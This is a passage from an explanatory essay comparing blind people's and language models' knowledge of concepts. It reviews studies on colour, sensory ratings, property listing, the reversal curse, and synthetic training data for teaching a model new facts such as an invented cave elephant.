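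There is still disagreement about whether people understand *why* things look as they do. Kim and others later asked blind and sighted adults about the colours of familiar things and the reasons for them. Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* reports that all the sighted participants said polar bears are white to blend in with the snow, while quite a few blind participants said they are black to absorb heat. Polar bears are not black, but black surfaces do absorb heat, which could help an Arctic animal keep warm. The people who gave this answer probably reasoned from causes instead of recalling a description. Their answer is harder to explain by the words that occur near "polar bear", though a system that learned enough from text might produce similar reasoning.

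### How colourful is an instruction manual?

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked people and a language model how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have, a feature of appearance that has a reason behind it. The 60 objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours would help only one of the objects do its job. For example, colour helps fairy tale books hold children's attention, which is not the purpose of instruction manuals. Another pair matched fruit sweets, whose colours indicate flavours, with mild painkillers.

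The participants were 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults. The researchers used 40 of the sighted adults as a reference group and compared everyone else with that group's average. They also asked the questions of a 2023 version of GPT-4 trained only on text.

On average, a blind participant's estimates correlated with the reference group's at 0.59, and a sighted participant's at 0.72. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted participants. Blind participants, sighted participants and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects for which colour was useful, and the size of this effect did not differ between them.

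These overall correlations partly reflect broad differences, such as sweets being more colourful than manuals. A stricter test uses the difference within each pair, such as how many more colours a person gives the fairy tale book than the manual. The researchers compared group averages of these differences, so the results are not directly comparable with the ones above.

| Groups compared | Correlation of differences within pairs |
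|---|---|
| Sighted and sighted | 0.86 |
| Blind and GPT-4 | 0.60 |
| Blind and sighted | 0.51 |
| Sighted and GPT-4 | 0.23 (not statistically significant) |

The blind participants' answers matched GPT-4's at least as well as they matched sighted people's. We would expect this if sighted people were partly remembering books and manuals they had seen, while blind people and GPT-4 had only language to go on. Hauptman and colleagues instead emphasize the difference between GPT-4 and the sighted group, and conclude that blind people and the model learn from language in partly different ways. The correlation of 0.60 is consistent with that conclusion. But with only 30 pairs, each of these figures is uncertain, and comparing final answers can't show how anyone arrived at them.

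Participants' explanations are more direct evidence about people. When asked about the fairy tale book, a sighted participant mentioned the ones at home, while a blind participant said such books are for children and colours get a child's attention. In both groups, estimates also closely followed separate ratings of how useful colour would be to each object (0.84 for sighted participants and 0.82 for blind ones). Hauptman and colleagues argue that blind people work out an object's colours from what its maker wanted. This takes less memory than learning the colours of every object, and it works for objects a person has never heard of. However, someone who had often heard about colourful fairy tale books could give the same estimate from memory, so the ratings alone do not prove that people reason this way.

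Explanations are much weaker evidence about GPT-4. Its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", a phrase it had presumably picked up from sighted writers, since it had never seen a manual. The researchers leave open whether such models acquire anything like a theory of why objects have colours. GPT-4 is also far behind the best models of 2026, so its unusual answers, such as an extremely high estimate for scrapbooking tape, do not show the limit of what a model can learn from text.

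### Touch, sound and gesture

Two studies from 2025 went beyond knowledge of appearance and examined how the senses contribute to blind people's concepts. In one, Speed and colleagues gave 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers 100 nouns and asked them to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience each thing through each sense. Ratings for vision were similar, averaging 4.1 among blind participants and 4.4 among sighted ones. Blind participants gave higher ratings for touch, averaging 3.4 compared with 2.7 among sighted participants.

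Blind people gave higher ratings for touch in four of the five categories, all except animals. Only two of the 20 animals were common pets, and Speed and colleagues suggest that participants had rarely had the chance to touch the others, such as alligators and storks. Touch can therefore make up for missing sight much more in a person's concept of a handbag than in their concept of an elephant.

The similar ratings for vision are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the question was how much *people* experience something by sight. Blind participants could have answered it from knowing that sighted people look at birds and butterflies. They also agreed less with sighted participants about which words were more visual than others. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was 0.55 for vision, 0.93 for touch and 0.94 for smell.

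Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025), in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, used gestures to study knowledge that is hard to put into words. They gave 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers six seconds to convey each of 60 words without speaking. The words named animals, objects that people handle (such as spoons) and large objects that they don't (such as bridges). Blind participants produced gestures for fewer of the animals and large objects than sighted participants did, but the groups did not differ significantly on objects that people handle. Blind participants were also less likely to act out an animal's movements with their own bodies, as someone might by swinging an arm like an elephant's trunk.

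Blind people have had less opportunity to watch others gesture, which might explain part of the difference, but that should also affect their gestures for spoons. After the experiment, blind participants said that animals were especially hard because they did not know how some animals move.

The same people then had a minute to write down features of each thing. The two groups listed many of the same kinds of features, and the largest differences again concerned animals. Blind participants mentioned colour and size less often and sounds more often. They tended to say only that something was colourful, where a sighted person might write that a lion is yellow. A blind person's description of an elephant might include its trumpeting but not its colour, even if the person knows that elephants are grey. Earlier research found that blind people who know that bananas are yellow are less likely than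 sighted people to use colour when judging how similar two things are. A fact learned from language is less prominent in a person's concept than one learned by sight.

### Learning without sight is not learning from text alone

Blind people are a better comparison for a text-only model than sighted people, but they are still very different from one because they have bodies and can touch and hear. A blind child can feel the trunk of a plastic elephant, hear a real elephant at the zoo and smell its enclosure. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* notes that people can learn about properties such as size and shape through touch as well as sight. A blind person who is told that an elephant is twice as tall as a man knows from their own body roughly how tall a man is.

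People also learn from conversation. A blind child who asks whether an elephant feels like a dog gets an answer from someone who knows what the child has already touched. During pretraining, a model receives text that people wrote for other readers, and it cannot ask about it.

The studies of blind people show that a person can learn a great deal about how elephants look without seeing one, though sight adds details that language often does not supply. The blind participants learned about elephants largely from language, but they understood that language with the help of everything they had touched, heard and done, so the studies do not show that a person could learn the same things without any senses.

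The closest people come to learning about the world from language alone is when someone born blind learns about colour, because nothing they hear or touch resembles grey. Blind people learn how colours relate to one another and what they are for. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites brain scans in which blind adults responded differently to words for things they cannot perceive, such as "rainbow", than to abstract words such as "freedom" or words for things they can feel and hear, such as "rain". But even their reasoning about colour draws on other experience. For example, a blind person who says that a picture book needs bright colours to hold a child's attention knows what it is like for something to hold their own attention.

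## Where do models' concepts match people's, and where do they differ?

A text-only language model has no senses. If part of people's concept of an elephant depends on the senses, a model should answer questions about that part differently from people. Researchers now give language models the tasks that psychologists developed to find out what people's concepts contain.

### Rating, comparing and listing

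The simplest method is to ask for ratings. A participant might rate how much people experience elephants through hearing, or how pleasant the word "elephant" is. Researchers then measure how closely a model's ratings of many words correlate with the average person's. Ratings are easy to compare, but the question suggests part of the answer. When asked about hearing, someone who never associates elephants with sound can still work out that they are loud.

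In a similarity task, participants get three words, such as "elephant", "rhino" and "trunk", and either pick the odd one out or choose which of two words is more like the third. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) describes both versions and reports 35,000 such judgements from each of 77 models. With enough choices, a program can place the words in a space where similar ones are close together. Participants don't have to explain their choices, but the choices don't show which features they were comparing. A person who pairs the elephant with the rhino may be thinking of size, skin or habitat.

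Similarity may not work like distance. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky, who argued in 1977 that people's judgements of similarity break the mathematical rules of distance. For example, the distance between two points is the same in both directions, but it may seem more natural to say that a mammoth is like an elephant than that an elephant is like a mammoth.

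Researchers can also ask participants to list whatever properties come to mind, without hinting at what to mention. But people leave out much of what they know, just as they rarely mention in conversation that an elephant is grey. Someone also has to sort the answers into categories, and two people doing this often disagree.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

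The human ratings came from two existing collections. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 words. Xu and colleagues used seven features from these ratings, including how positive or exciting a word is, how easy it is to imagine and how big a thing it names. They called these features non-sensorimotor because none of them concerns a particular sense or movement. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience things through six senses (the usual five, plus sensations inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body. The two collections share 4,442 words.

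The models agreed with people best on the non-sensorimotor features. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, an earlier version of the work, reported these correlations for the two OpenAI models:

| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor features (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and actions (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easy the thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
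| Experience through vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through actions of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

People disagree with one another, so the researchers tested whether a model agreed with an individual person as closely as two people agree with each other. They found no evidence that GPT-4 did worse than the human level on any of the seven non-sensorimotor features. It also matched that level on four of the six senses and two of the five kinds of action. The other three models fell short on every sense and action. The human benchmark is rough, though, because only 105 pairs of people had rated enough of the same words on the senses.

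Another test treated each word's ratings as coordinates to see whether models arrange words as people do. For example, people place pasta closer to noodles than to roses, even though pasta and roses both have a strong smell. All four models agreed with people less on actions than on non-sensorimotor features, by about 0.21 for the OpenAI models and more than 0.2 for the Google models. For the senses, agreement was only about 0.02 lower than for non-sensorimotor features in the OpenAI models, but more than 0.2 lower in the Google models.

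Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness on actions. Writers may describe movements less often than appearances, or people may need a body to learn about movements. The first could also help explain why blind participants in Mamus and colleagues' study had trouble conveying animals through gestures.

The ratings measure knowledge *about* human experience. Given the original instructions, the models replied that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked what "human beings" experience instead of what "you" experience. A model could answer this correctly from what people have written, as blind people could when Speed and colleagues asked them a similar question about vision.

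### Did training on images help?

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features connected with sight. For each of the 18 features, Xu and colleagues calculated how strongly people's ratings correlated with their ratings for vision. The strength of this correlation accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation across features in GPT-4's improvement, and about 26 per cent in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Ratings for touch improved as well, perhaps because how an object looks suggests how it feels. Xu and colleagues think that training on images probably helped, and that knowledge gained from pictures spread to related features.

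This evidence is indirect, because the models in each pair also differed in other ways that the companies have not fully disclosed. It is also uncertain whether GPT-4 learned from images. Xu and colleagues describe it as trained on text and images, whereas Hauptman and colleagues treated another 2023 version as text-only. The visual features also had the most room for improvement, because GPT-3.5 was so poor at them. This can't fully explain GPT-4's larger gain on those features, since GPT-3.5 was nearly as poor at actions of the foot or leg, where GPT-4 gained much less.

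Images may not have been necessary. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compares people's ratings of 751 nouns with those of 21 models on 14 features, such as colour, sound, emotion and time. On the sensory features, the ratings from Qwen3 8B, a text-only model with about eight billion weights, correlated with people's at 0.81. Qwen3-VL 8B, a model of similar size that also takes images, reached only 0.30. The two models differ in other ways too, so this gap doesn't show that using images makes a model's ratings less like people's. But the Qwen3 8B result does show that a text-only model can rate sensory features much as people do.

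Size seems to matter more. The text-only Llama 3.1 went from −0.16 with 8 billion weights to 0.73 with 70 billion. Gemma 3, which accepts images, went from −0.09 with 4 billion to 0.70 with 27 billion. A larger model may be better at picking up sensory information from text, or simply better at using a rating scale.

Larger models did no better on movement. On the one feature about movement, Llama's correlation fell slightly, from 0.53 to 0.50, as the model grew. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Google's strongest models at the time, scored 0.12. This fits the weakness on actions that Xu and colleagues found in much older models.

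### What comes to mind unprompted

Ratings test whether a model can assess a feature that someone else has named. Chlapanis and colleagues also wanted to know which features models mention on their own. They focused on abstract concepts, which no one can see or touch and which people often explain through experience. A person asked about art, for example, might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

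The researchers used the same 21 models to repeat two earlier experiments. In the first, each model listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model then sorted the answers into four categories: things people perceive or do, feelings and other internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. The second experiment used 236 abstract words, five properties per word and different categories. For each word, the researchers compared the share of the models' answers in each category with the share of human participants' answers.

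| Correlation with people | Abstract words, first experiment | Abstract words, second experiment | Concrete words, second experiment | Ratings of named features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on each task | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Two groups of people | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.78–0.89 |

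The ranges in the bottom row are the paper's different estimates for the same comparison. On the lower estimate for ratings, the best model agrees with people almost as well as two groups of people agree with each other. No model comes close when listing properties.

The models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned feelings less. Models and people mentioned things one can perceive or do about equally often, but for different words. Larger models did no better. Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights did worse than the version with 4 billion, and Qwen3 8B did better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on both sets of abstract words.

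Chlapanis and colleagues argue that the gap between models and people is specific to abstract concepts. Their results for concrete words, which are more relevant to the elephant example, only partly support this. The models did better on concrete words than on abstract ones, but their best correlation with people was 0.53, compared with more than 0.9 between groups of people.

The comparison with groups of people exaggerates the gap, however. In the second experiment, about 30 people listed properties for each word, and averaging their answers removes much of the variation between individuals. If R is the correlation between two such groups and n is the number of people in each, a standard formula estimates the correlation between two individuals as

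r = R / (n − (n − 1)R)

For abstract words, R is 0.91 and n is 30, so r is about 0.25. One person's answers should then correlate with a group's average at about 0.48, the square root of r × R. The best model's correlation of 0.36 looks much less strange when compared with 0.48.

A gap remains even so. The researchers averaged ten runs of each model, which removes some random variation and should have given the model an advantage over a person who answered once. On abstract words, the models also resembled one another more than they resembled people. If the models merely varied as individual people do, we would not expect them all to differ from people in the same way.

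Differences in procedure could explain part of the remaining gap. The words in the first experiment came from a German study, and the models received English translations. Sorting the answers also takes some judgement, since two people who sorted a sample in the German study agreed on only 77 per cent of it. Using a model to sort the answers does not seem to have caused the gap, because re-sorting three models' answers by hand changed the average correlation by only about 0.01.

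Chlapanis and colleagues attribute models' heavy use of verbal associations to being trained to predict text, and doubt that larger models or more text would close the gap with people. Later stages of training are another possible cause. Companies train assistants to give informative answers, which might make them more likely to offer a related idea than a feeling. Comparing the same models before and after those stages would help separate the two explanations.

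### Looking for the missing features inside Gemma

A model might leave out feelings and sensations because it lacks the information, or because it has the information and doesn't use it. To find out which, Chlapanis and colleagues examined two versions of Gemma 3 with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's vector down into a few active features from a very large set. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents from the text that activates it.

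The researchers had another model write ten sentences ending in each of 426 nouns, then removed the final word. They recorded which features were active in Gemma just before it predicted the missing word, and checked whether the activity of these features tracked human ratings of the 751 nouns from the rating task.

For most kinds of rating, the best feature's correlation with people's ratings was between 0.6 and 0.8. This included the senses, although the two versions of Gemma were poor at rating sensory features when asked. The correlations were weaker for space, quantity and time. With so many words, picking the best of many features is very unlikely to produce correlations of 0.6 by chance.

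The researchers also forced some features to stay highly active while the smaller Gemma listed properties. A feature linked to social ratings increased social properties by 14.7 per cent, and one linked to the senses increased sensorimotor properties by 5.3 per cent. The features therefore affect what the model writes, but some also respond to words outside their category, so they are not pure measures of "social" or "sensory".

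Gemma seems to encode at least some of the information that people use, but does not include it in its output as people do. If the same is true of elephants, a model could omit smell when listing an elephant's properties and still encode information about how strongly elephants smell.

### Is an elephant more like a rhino or a trunk?

In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), people judging which words were similar sometimes matched them by association, pairing "cat" with "meow" or "dryer" with "lint". Language models more often matched them by type, pairing "cat" with "rat" or "dryer" with "dishwasher". The researchers based this on a small set of examples and call it tentative.

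We would expect word vectors to match concepts by type, since they place "elephant" closer to "rhino" than to "trunk". A person who has watched an elephant drink may connect elephants with trunks more readily than with rhinos.

This seems to conflict with *The Grounding Gap*, where models relied on association more than people did. But the categories differ, because verbal associations there included ideas related to an abstract word, whereas a cat's meow is something people hear. In both cases, the models used some connections that come from experience less than people did. Still, whether models are more or less associative than people depends on the task.

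### Robins, penguins and typical mammals

People consider some members of a category better examples than others, which psychologists call typicality. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people how good an example of its category each thing was, and they considered a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. A dog is probably a more typical mammal than an elephant, though both are equally mammals.

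Researchers have compared human ratings of this kind with the vectors of more than 40 language models. They first used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group words by their vectors. The groups matched people's categories fairly well, at about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Word2vec did about as well as much newer models, which fits Nava and Wyart's analysis.

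The models matched people less well within categories. If typicality shaped a model's vectors, "robin" should lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. For most modern models, the correlation between a word's closeness to its category name and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. For word2vec, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.44, depending on the set of ratings.

The researchers also measured how efficiently a set of categories summarises its members. Their score, L, adds two costs:

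L = I + βD

I is the amount of information needed to identify a thing's group. D is the average squared distance between each vector and the centre of its group, and β sets how much D counts. A lower score means a better balance between having few groups and keeping each group compact.

Suppose the words are eight animals. Putting them all in one group makes I zero, but D is large because the group includes everything from elephants to ants. Giving each animal its own group makes D zero, but I is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. With two groups of four, such as large animals and small ones, I is log₂ 8 − log₂ 4, or 1 bit, and D is between its values in the other two cases.

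The groups from the models' vectors scored lower than people's categories. One interpretation is that models tend to form compact summaries, while people keep extra detail because it helps them explain and predict things. Counting whales as mammals, for example, makes the group less compact but helps people predict how whales breathe.

The result is weak evidence for that interpretation, because k-means chooses groups to keep them compact. People form categories for many other reasons, so theirs are unlikely to score as well. Among 13 models, the score also had no clear relation to results on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

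Critics also objected that an early version of the analysis used only the fixed embeddings that a model starts with, which leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes a transformer from word2vec.

The latest version partly answers this objection. The researchers put each word in a short sentence, such as "This is a robin", and took its vector from the layer whose groups best matched people's categories. This improved the grouping, but the correlations with typicality stayed low and often fell, so the starting vectors can't be the only reason for the weak correlations. Still, the distance between "robin" and "bird" is only one way to look for typicality. A model might rate the typicality of robins and penguins much as people do if asked directly, just as the models in *The Grounding Gap* did better when the question named a feature.

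### Does a model have one concept of an elephant?

A person who lists an elephant's properties, rates its size and compares it with a rhino seems to use the same knowledge each time. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models do the same. It used three techniques from psychology to estimate how people and models organise concepts of tools and of reptiles and amphibians.

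The three techniques gave much the same structure for people, and it also held across cultures and languages. Each structure from a model was fairly similar to people's, but the same model's structures varied more from task to task than people's did.

Suresh and colleagues' proposed explanation is that people may have a common "core" of knowledge that changes little from task to task, while a transformer's vector for a word depends heavily on the surrounding text. A LessWrong post, *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories*, quotes this explanation and argues that the senses supply the core. Suresh and colleagues suggest only that sensory knowledge might help people organise their concepts more coherently.

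This explanation overstates the contrast with transformers, because a transformer's weights and its starting embedding for "elephant" stay the same from task to task. Researchers could also test the argument about the senses. If sight provides much of the core, blind people's concepts of things they have never touched should vary more between tasks than sighted people's.

The models in the 2023 experiment are several generations old. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still cites the finding as a basic difference between people and models, but does not show that it holds for newer models. The closest evidence is in *The Grounding Gap*, where models from 2026 matched people well in ratings but poorly in lists of properties. Their resemblance to people still depends on the task. However, the tasks used different words, and the researchers compared models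 with people, not each model with itself.

### What a match shows

When a model's judgements match people's, the match may reveal little about how either learned to make them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* describes research in which people judged two notes less similar the further apart they were, except that similarity rose again for notes an octave apart. GPT-3's judgements followed the same pattern. People can hear that notes an octave apart sound alike, but GPT-3 cannot hear and must have learned the pattern from text. Likewise, if a model and a child gave elephants the same ratings, that would not show how either had learned about elephants.

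If a model that lacks some source of knowledge gives the same answer as people, that source is not necessary for the answer. Text-only models now rate the sensory features of words much as people do, so giving such ratings does not require senses. Someone who thinks a concept must include more than the ability to give these ratings has to name something that a learner with the full concept could do but a text-only model could not.

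A difference between models' concepts and people's is just as hard to interpret. Models may do poorly on movement because they have no body, or because writers leave out how an action feels, which their readers already know. If the missing descriptions are the cause, adding detailed descriptions of movement to a model's training text should help. If the lack of a body is the cause, a model that learns by controlling a robot should improve even without new text.

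Such tests need models that differ in only one part of their training. Commercial models are unsuitable because each new version usually differs from the last in size, training text and later training, as well as in whether it has learned from pictures.

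## Can a language model be taught a concept by a definition, a lesson or a story?

Suppose zoologists discover a dwarf elephant and name it the tammock. A person could learn a lot from one sentence: "The tammock is the only elephant that lives in caves." They would assume that a tammock has a trunk, and they could name the animal if someone asked which elephant lives in caves.

A user can put the same sentence in a language model's prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged and helps only while the sentence is there. A developer can instead train the model on the sentence, which changes the weights, so the model might later answer questions about tammocks without the sentence in the prompt. Step 4 of the elephant argument, that better teaching might reduce the data a model needs, is mainly about training. Training models on new material also allows cleaner experiments than comparing commercial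 models, because researchers can change only the lesson.

### A definition in the prompt

If the prompt contains the tammock sentence followed by "Which elephant lives in caves?", attention can carry information from "tammock" to the point where the answer begins. Both halves of the fact come before the question, so it matters little which half is first. Anything else the model needs to answer, including what it learned about elephants in pretraining, comes from its weights.

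In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can work out a concept from a description. Each prompt gave worked examples about other things, then a description such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", and the model had to supply the word ("moon"). Meta's Llama 3 70B gave the exact word for 79.5 per cent of a large set of objects with one worked example, and for 89.5 per cent with 24.

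The researchers tested whether Llama was copying labels from the prompt by including the test description itself as an example, labelled with a random word or string of letters. When this was the only example, Llama repeated the false label. As the researchers added correct examples about other objects, it gave the real word more often. A user who wants to give a familiar thing a new name might therefore find that the model goes back to the name it learned in pretraining.

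The researchers also used the vector Llama produced at the end of each description to predict people's judgements. The table compares the results with those from FastText, a model related to word2vec.

| Prediction of people's judgements | Llama 3 70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two words (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Odd one out of three pictured objects | 52% | 43% |
| Category an object belongs to | 91% | 78% |

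Random guessing would pick the odd one out 33 per cent of the time, and people disagree enough that no method could get much above 68 per cent. Llama's vectors also predicted ratings of particular features, such as how fast animals are, with a median correlation of 0.82, and some of the brain activity of people looking at pictures of the objects. Their predictions were worst when people's choices depended on colour or texture. Kim and colleagues' blind and sighted participants also agreed least about colour.

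Llama's pretraining data almost certainly included text about all these objects. The experiment therefore shows that a description can lead a model to a detailed concept it already has, but it did not test whether a description can give it a new one.

### One example or several

A teacher can also give examples instead of a definition. In the number game, a player sees up to four numbers that share some property and judges which other numbers from 1 to 100 belong with them. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared existing data from people with the answers OpenAI's o1-mini gave to 255 sets of examples.

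When given a single number, such as 10, people accepted some nearby numbers and some that fitted a rule, such as multiples of 5. The model mostly accepted only the number it had been given. The difference shrank with more examples. By four examples, a formula much like the one Xu and Tenenbaum used for the word "fep" predicted the model's answers about as well as it predicted people's.

Bazigaran and Sohn also tried a version of the formula that leaves out how plausible each meaning seemed beforehand and selects the meaning that makes the examples most probable. It fitted o1-mini best and people worst of all the versions they tried.

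If such a learner sees only the example 10, the meaning "just 10" gives that example a probability of 1, while "multiples of 10" gives it 1/10, because there are ten multiples up to 100. The learner therefore accepts only 10, like a child who thinks "elephant" refers only to the elephant in front of them. If the examples are 10 and 70, "just 10" is impossible. The range from 10 to 70 contains 61 numbers, so it gives the pair a probability of (1/61)², or about 0.0003, while "multiples of 10" gives it (1/10)², or 0.01. With these two examples, the learner generalises to other multiples of 10.

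This is limited evidence about models in general. There is no one correct way to generalise from a single number, so a model that accepts only that number may be interpreting the instructions cautiously. The models also date from 2024. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B, which generalised less systematically than o1-mini.

### The same definition in the weights

Training a model on the tammock sentence makes "caves" more likely after "The tammock is the only elephant that lives in", but nothing in the procedure makes "tammock" more likely after "The elephant that lives in caves is called the".

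In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed how much the order in which a fact is stated matters. They trained GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, always with the name and the description in the same order. They then asked about each fact in both orders.

| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in the reverse order |
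|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model failed to produce the right name, it also gave that name no higher probability than a random one. The training set contained 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the original order, and adding much more data did not help. When the researchers put a fact in the prompt instead, models could reverse it easily.

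The same pattern appeared in questions about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. People's memory can depend on order too. For example, the alphabet is harder to recite backwards. But someone who has learned that tammocks live in caves can usually say which elephant lives in caves.

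The models' difficulty seems to come from word order rather than confusion about what the relation means. In controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models trained on facts in both orders answered almost equally well in both directions.

Developers can also change what the model has to predict. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary next-token training with methods that blank out parts of a sentence and train the model to restore them. Models trained only on next-token prediction still scored near zero on reversals. On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, BERT, which is trained only to fill in blanks, scored 86 per cent. Gemma 3 4B scored 45 per cent after training that combined blanks with next-token prediction. The score fell to zero when the researchers never blanked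 out the answer to the reversed question, so the models could produce "tammock" from "lives in caves" only after being trained to do so.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then found little sign that the successful models had joined the two directions into a single piece of knowledge. The vector for a fact and the vector for its reverse stayed far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish the step between them from the step to some other fact. The researchers conclude that the models probably store two separate entries, though their tests could have missed a more complicated link. A model could then correctly answer both "Where does the tammock live?" and "Which elephant lives in caves?" with nothing stored that connects the two answers.

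### Gruds and abmes

A person can do more with a new fact than reverse it. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested other uses of new facts with 110 categories of animals and objects. They based the categories on real ones but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. For example, gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals) and abmes are rony (warm-blooded), so gruds must be rony.

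The researchers wrote 2,200 short documents about these categories. They either trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on them or put a large sample in its prompt. The model did better with the documents in the prompt, particularly on reversals and on deductions like the one about gruds. It still reversed some facts after training, perhaps because related facts pointed to the same answer. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings might use that to connect eagles with birds, even if it has only read that "birds include eagles".

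One of the tests closely resembles the tammock example. The documents stated only that one category belonged to a larger one, and the questions covered everything that follows from this. The model did poorly on these questions after training, and putting the documents in the prompt barely helped. But the larger category also had a nonsense name, so the model had to learn about that category too. Tammocks should be easier, because a model has already learned a lot about elephants.

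As a remedy, Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the documents in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and conclusions, which they added to the training text. Training on this larger set often worked better than putting the original documents in the prompt, even though the additions contained no new information about the invented world. The model could already draw many of the conclusions from a prompt, but to use them after training, it had to be trained on text that stated them.

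### Why one wording is not enough

*Physics of Language Models* (2023) investigated where language models store facts they learn in training. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They then trained the models to answer questions about half the people and tested the models on the other half.

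In a companion instalment of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models trained on one biography of each person answered 9.7 per cent of questions correctly. Models trained on five biographies of each person that differed in wording and sentence order answered more than 96.6 per cent correctly. A model could reproduce a biography word for word and still be unable to answer a question about where the person was born.

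The models differed in how they stored the facts. When each biography appeared in only one form, the model spread the information about an employer over the words that came before it, including the birthplace and the university, so a question that mentioned only the name did not retrieve it. When the order and wording varied, the name was the only reliable clue, and the model attached the facts to it. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which a model gathers facts about a subject at the last token of its name.

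Rewording the biographies of some people also improved answers about people whose biographies appeared only once. A model that has read varied descriptions of many animals may therefore need fewer sentences about the tammock than this experiment suggests.

### Turning a few documents into many

A developer who has only one description of the tammock can have a model write more text about it. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this approach on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then wrote about how pairs and groups of three of these were related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the length of the originals.

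Llama 3 8B initially answered 39.5 per cent of four-choice questions about the texts correctly. Training on the original texts lowered its score slightly. Training on the expanded version raised it to 56.2 per cent, and this gain was more than 80 per cent of the gain from letting the model look up passages while answering. Training on plain paraphrases helped much less, even as the researchers added more of them.

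Yang and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model of memory. Suppose one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C. A learner that memorises only what it reads never connects A with C, but a writer that can see the whole text can add a sentence connecting them. Repeating this gradually adds the connections that follow from the original text. If nothing in the text connects two things, more writing can't link them, so the gains eventually level off.

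Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, went further and had a model choose how to study each document, for example by putting events on a timeline, linking a fact to a related one or making up a quiz. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on obscure facts from a small part of Wikipedia. Each method in the middle four rows of the table used about four billion words of study material.

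| How the model studied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 7% |
| Repeating the articles | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Questions and answers | 48% |
| Study methods chosen for each article | 66% |
| No extra training, but with the article in the prompt | 66% |

Varied study thus enabled the model to recall facts from its weights as well as from the prompt, but this held only for simple recall and took an enormous amount of text. On questions about company finances, many of which require reasoning, the model still did much better with the document in the prompt. Recall also fell when the researchers added more articles to the study material, but changing the training settings and mixing in more ordinary text restored most of it.

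*KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding variety by replacing random tokens in each sentence while still training the model to predict the original next token. One sentence then yields many slightly different training examples, with less compute than having a second model write them.

A good training set for the tammock would therefore contain much more than the definition. It might include "The cave-dwelling elephant is called the tammock," "Like other elephants, tammocks feed their young on milk," and an explanation of why a cave-dwelling animal might be small. A person who had read only the definition could work out most of this when asked, but a developer who wants the model to answer reliably from its weights has to include much of it in the training set.

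### Stories and textbooks for machines

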